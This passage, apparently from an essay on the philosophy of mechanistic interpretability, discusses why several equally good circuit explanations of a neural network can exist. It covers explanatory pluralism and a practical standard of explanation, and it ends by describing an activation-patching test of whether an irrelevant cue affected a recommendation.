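*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a network's behaviour on a given range of inputs has a single ideal explanation: the computations it actually performs. An explanation has to match the network's intermediate states layer by layer, not just its outputs. On this view, finding 85 perfect circuits suggests that the test was too weak.

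A complete copy of the network would match every intermediate state, but nobody could understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to be compressed, but compression can again leave more than one explanation to choose from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two mirror-image explanations that are equally simple, so we cannot choose between them by picking the simpler one. For example, if two units carry the same signal with the same weight, and either would be enough, the smallest circuit contains only one of them, and it could be either.

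*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether there is one true way to divide a network into parts. It defends explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding something often takes several models that serve different purposes. This view fits the example of "Mary", "John" and "the", where two output measures gave different results because each measured something different.

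Accepting several explanations is less helpful when they answer the same question. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* accepts that explanations with different aims can coexist, but the ones it presents differ on the network's internal steps even though they share an aim and a standard of success. It considers a more practical standard, under which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions from different starting points.

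The practical standard works as long as the rival explanations agree about the case at hand. It fails when a doctor needs to know whether an irrelevant cue affected a recommendation and one circuit includes the cue but another leaves it out. A researcher can still test whether the cue mattered without choosing between whole circuits. The researcher states the output measure in advance, replaces the representation of the cue with its value from a matched case, and sees whether the recommendation changes.
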